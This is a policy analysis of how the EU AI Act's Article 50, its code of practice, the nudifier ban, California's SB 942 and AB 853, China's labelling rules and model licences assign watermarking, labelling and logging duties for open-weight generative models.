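One form of differential privacy works without a trusted operator, because each device adds the noise before sending anything. Suppose a program for running local models reports once a month whether its user has asked for malware. It sends the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure that a particular "yes" is true, but a researcher can estimate from many reports how many users asked for malware.

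This method makes the estimate much less accurate. With 10,000 laptops, it would typically be off by about 87 users. An operator who collected truthful answers and published a total with the same level of privacy would typically be off by only one or two. Reports from laptops could therefore show whether a common use, such as coding, was growing, but they would miss 20 people writing malware. Those 20 could also turn off the reporting or make the program always answer "no".

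## What laws and licences require, and of whom

European law places its marking and record-keeping duties on companies and professionals. It does not require people to report on their own use of a local model, so an open-weight model can be passed on several times and end up with someone who has no duties under that law.

Suppose a company in Paris trains an image model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. A small company in Lisbon builds a phone app that uses them. A man in Ghent downloads the same weights to his laptop, makes a realistic picture of his mayor taking a bribe, and posts it online. Whether either company or the man had to mark that picture depends on how the law classifies each of them.

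### Article 50 and its dates

The main European rule on marking is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

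Providers must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must add a visible label, but only to deepfakes and to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The table lists two other duties in the Act that matter for open models.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
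|---|---|---|---|
| Mark output and make the mark detectable | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Not supply or use "nudifier" systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Keep logs of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

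*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the Lisbon company had a turnover of €2 million, it could pay at most €60,000 for leaving out the marks. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

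### The developer of the model

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk systems, so Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, concludes that it has little practical effect.

An open licence therefore doesn't exempt the Paris company from Article 50. The company may still have no duty to mark anything, because the article covers AI systems and the company published only a model. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final guidelines say that open-source systems remain subject to Article 50 but components such as models and data fall outside it. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, though the Commission encourages their developers to add marks voluntarily.

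A model becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as an interface, so a file of weights on its own is not a system. If the Paris company also ran a website where visitors could type a description and receive a picture, the website would be a system and the company would be its provider. A download that combines the weights with a program for entering prompts also looks like a complete system, but a court may have to decide how much added software is enough to make it one.

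The legal duty to mark pictures falls on whoever builds the app. But only a mark in the weights is likely to appear in pictures that people make with their own software, and the model's developer is in the best position to put it there.

The European code of practice that Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted addresses this gap mainly through voluntary measures. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" for voluntary ones. It encourages model developers to build in a watermark and supply a detector before they release a model. A developer can also sign the code for its models, and the commitments then apply to those models "as appropriate", a phrase open to dispute.

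App makers might put some commercial pressure on model developers to provide marks. The Lisbon company needs marks that meet the legal standard, and the code lets it rely on the developer's marks, test results and documentation, so it may prefer a model that comes with them. But a separate marking program alongside the weights would serve the app just as well. This pressure therefore gives the developer little reason to attempt a mark that lasts when people run the model on their own machines.

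Another part of the Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the developer of an open-source model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The developer doesn't have to write technical documentation or prepare information for app makers unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. These rules don't require a watermark.

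Article 50 also applies to foreign companies if people use their system's output in the EU, so a provider could not avoid it just by moving abroad. Under the guidelines, however, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough on its own to bind a foreign company that never offered its system there.

A company that modifies someone else's system and supplies it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the original system. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the Paris weights and uploads the result has again published only a model, so most of the modified models on Hugging Face probably fall outside Article 50 too.

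### The repository

Hugging Face has no duty under Article 50 to check the weights it stores. It did not develop the Paris company's model and does not use it, so it is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission takes a similar view of platforms that only pass on other people's AI-generated pictures or text. It strongly encourages them to preserve marks but does not hold them responsible under the Act.

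The answer could change if the repository runs the model, as Hugging Face does on the test page that Rijsbosch and colleagues used. Such a page is a system, so it should have a provider. The definition of a provider depends on whose name the system carries, so it is unclear who the provider is when a page shows both the site's name and the developer's.

### The app maker

The Lisbon company has the clearest duty. It is a provider because it supplies an image generator under its own name, even though it didn't train a model. It can use marks from the Paris company or a specialist firm, but it remains responsible if they don't work.

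The code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video, and text inside a file such as a PDF. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens need no mark because they are too short to mark reliably.

If the app runs the model on the customer's phone, the code's exception for signing keys in local deployment applies, but the code has no similar exception for watermarks. The app must still add a watermark, even though a skilled customer could extract the weights and run them in another program.

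The company must also offer a free detector. If it has fewer than a million monthly users and the detector is expensive to run, it may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but never journalists, researchers or the authorities. If the company closes and nobody replaces a detector it developed, it must give that detector to the authorities so that they can still check old pictures.

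Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One option is a "signpost", a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector, so that a newspaper, for example, would not have to try one after another.

The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning of the content, "to the extent technically feasible". The code's section on robustness does not mention fine-tuning or merging the model, which did the most damage in the durability experiments. The code also sets no minimum detection rate. Until common benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal ones, so two companies could both report good results for marks of very different quality.

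Under Measure 1.2 of the code, signatories promise to make their best efforts to keep metadata that is already in a picture when a user uploads it for editing. They may not sell or promote tools for evading marks, and they must forbid customers to remove metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as research. For free and open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough in place of that ban. An outright ban would restrict what people may do with the software, which conflicts with the usual definition of open source. The Paris company can therefore sign the code and still let the Lisbon company decide whether the metadata stays, though the Lisbon company has its own legal duty to mark.

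The marking requirement exempts some output, including source code, short outputs, translations and routine editing such as correcting grammar. A coding tool like Cursor may therefore have little to mark, even though it uses an open-weight model commercially on a large scale.

The Portuguese market surveillance authority would normally enforce the duty against the Lisbon company. The EU's AI Office has a smaller role, handling systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large platforms or search engines. An affected person can complain to the authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026).

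An inspector can check an app for marks without access to its logs by generating a few pictures and running the company's detector on them, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. Judging how well the marks survive takes more work, but the authority can ask for the company's test records.

### The private user

The man in Ghent does not have to label his picture. The European Commission changed its position on cases like his while preparing the guidelines. Conventus Law reported that under the draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy decisions could not rely on the exception for personal use. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a later set of answers about the guidelines, treats making deepfakes and sharing them on social media as personal use when someone acts in a personal capacity.

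If he regularly earned money from such pictures, he would be a deployer and would have to label them. Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, so a watermark or metadata would not be enough. The label could be less prominent on an obviously satirical work. A Belgian authority would have to find him before it could fine him for leaving out the label.

His picture can therefore circulate without a mark even though nobody has broken Article 50. The Paris company published only a model, Hugging Face stored it, and he acted privately. If he had used the Lisbon app, its provider would have had to add a watermark and signed metadata. The mayor may still have a claim for defamation, since the exception covers only the AI Act, but a court case needs an identifiable defendant.

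### Who has signed the code

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that their marks meet the legal standard, and may receive more requests for information. Reed Smith says authorities can reduce a fine for a company that follows the code. Signing does not prove compliance, and authorities can still investigate companies that sign.

On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the provider section. They included Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all of which have released open-weight models, and Resemble AI, which makes the open speech generator Chatterbox. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, Stability AI and Hugging Face were not on the list.

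A company's absence is not evidence that it breaks the law, because it may use other marks or supply only models. But the Chinese developers also run chat services, which are systems and are subject to a marking duty if the companies offer them in the EU.

We can also infer little about released weights from a signature. Meta must mark pictures from an image generator it offers to Europeans, but on Reed Smith's reading of the guidelines, Article 50 doesn't require it to put a watermark into a model it only publishes for download.

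The code has had a more visible effect on closed models. Anthropic signed it for both its models and its systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that the company marks output for users everywhere, not only in Europe. Anthropic says its text watermark survives copying and light editing.

OpenAI also signed, which commits it to watermarking plain text of more than 200 tokens from its own services. That commitment would cover an essay a student generates with ChatGPT, but probably not one generated with gpt-oss on a laptop. A teacher using OpenAI's detector could therefore catch the first essay and miss the second, although both came from OpenAI models.

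### The ban on nudifier systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December.

Under the conditions Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

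The wording about technical modification could matter a great deal for open image generators. The Lisbon company can keep a filter on its own server, where customers can't remove it, but users who downloaded Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its filter. A regulator could argue that such a small change is not a "significant technical modification" and that the filter is therefore not an adequate safeguard. That argument would give developers a reason to keep explicit images out of the training data. Someone could still fine-tune the model to produce them, but the developer would have a better argument that this was a significant modification by someone else.

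The ban shares some of Article 50's limits. It covers systems, so someone who uploads weights fine-tuned to undress people might argue that they have supplied only a component. It also works poorly against private abusers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. National criminal law has to deal with most of them. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to share fake intimate pictures without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

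### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must record events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them.

These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 amendments, reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A&O Shearman had reported both dates as common ground during the negotiations.

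The duty to keep a log also applies to users of open-weight models. A recruitment agency that used one to rank applicants would need a log even if it ran the model on its own server. An authority could use the log to find out when the system ran and perhaps why it rejected someone. But the Act does not require hash chains or outside copies, so the authority might not be able to tell whether the agency had edited the log before handing it over.

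Most of the misuse in this field would not appear in the logs that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone can use it to write fraudulent letters. The Act has no general rule that a host must log every request, though a host may keep records for its own reasons or because another law requires them.

### California's rules for licensees and repositories

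Senate Bill 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, has a more direct rule for companies that license a generative system and then alter it. The law covers systems with more than a million monthly users. The company that produces the system must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio it generates; the law does not cover text. The company's contracts must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

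Revoking a licence can work for a business that licenses the system to known customers, but a developer of open weights usually doesn't know who has them. Some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are also irrevocable, so a developer covered by the law could not use one unchanged and still be able to revoke it.

California's Assembly Bill 853, enacted in 2025, moved the start of these rules to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. Hugging Face would then have a duty in California when it hosts such systems for download, whereas Article 50 gives it no duty at that stage.

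The law's effect will depend on the word "knowingly". A repository can't easily test every model, and the law gives it little reason to look for problems. A complaint about a particular model would be harder to ignore. It is also unclear what the repository should do about a model whose mark comes from a separate program. The uploaded package might add the mark when people run it as intended, but any user could leave that program out.

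The same law requires large online platforms to tell users about provenance data in the content they carry and forbids them from knowingly removing it. The state's attorney general, along with city and county lawyers, can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The federal government could still override or challenge such state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order alone could not cancel California's law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

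### China's labelling measures

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and bind more of the parties that handle AI-generated content. A service that generates the content must record its origin in the file's metadata and add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people. Social media platforms must check for the metadata and warn users when they find it, and also flag content that merely seems to be AI-generated. App stores must check an app's labelling before they accept it.

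Individuals who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. If the man with the picture of his mayor had posted it on a Chinese platform, he would have had to declare it even though he made it privately on his own laptop. The measures do not require him to build a mark into the model, and they bind online services rather than people who only publish weights. Enforcement against him would depend on the platform recognising an unmarked picture as AI-generated.

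Under the Chinese rules, a service may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep records about that user for at least six months. A film studio or an activist can get a picture without the label this way, but the activist's name may then be in a log that officials can obtain. A European provider can't drop the machine-readable mark in return for keeping a record of the customer.

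### Use restrictions in model licences

A developer can also set rules through its licence. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids uses such as exploiting children or spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include the same restrictions. On paper, the restrictions in a licence like this would still apply to the Paris weights when they are used in the Lisbon app or on the Ghent laptop.

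The Stable Diffusion licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely. The developer has no technical means to restrict a copy on a private computer, so the clause adds little to the developer's actual control.

Some licences also cover safety modules and marks. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for its image model FLUX.1 [dev] requires users to filter the model's output or review it before distributing it. Where the law requires it, users must also disclose that the output is AI-generated. Other popular licences, including MIT and Apache 2.0, contain no restrictions on harmful uses.

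Lawyers disagree about how enforceable use restrictions are. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. This helps owners of ordinary software because copyright applies to anyone who copies it, including people who never agreed to the licence. Copyright may not protect model weights in the same way, because US law requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights.

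If copyright did not cover the weights, the licence would be only a contract between the developer and the people who accepted its terms. Someone downloading the weights might click a button to accept those terms, but a friend who later copied the files from that person's laptop might never have agreed to them.

Even a valid licence needs someone to enforce it. The developer normally has the right to sue, but the mayor in the picture is not a party to the licence. The developer would have to identify the user and pay for a lawsuit that might recover little money. No court appears to have enforced a restriction on harmful use in the licence of an open-weight model.

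These restrictions are more likely to influence the Lisbon company. It has a public name, customers and a place in an app store, so it could lose business over a breach even without a court judgment. The developer could also ask a repository to remove a modified model that breaks the licence, though existing copies would still work.
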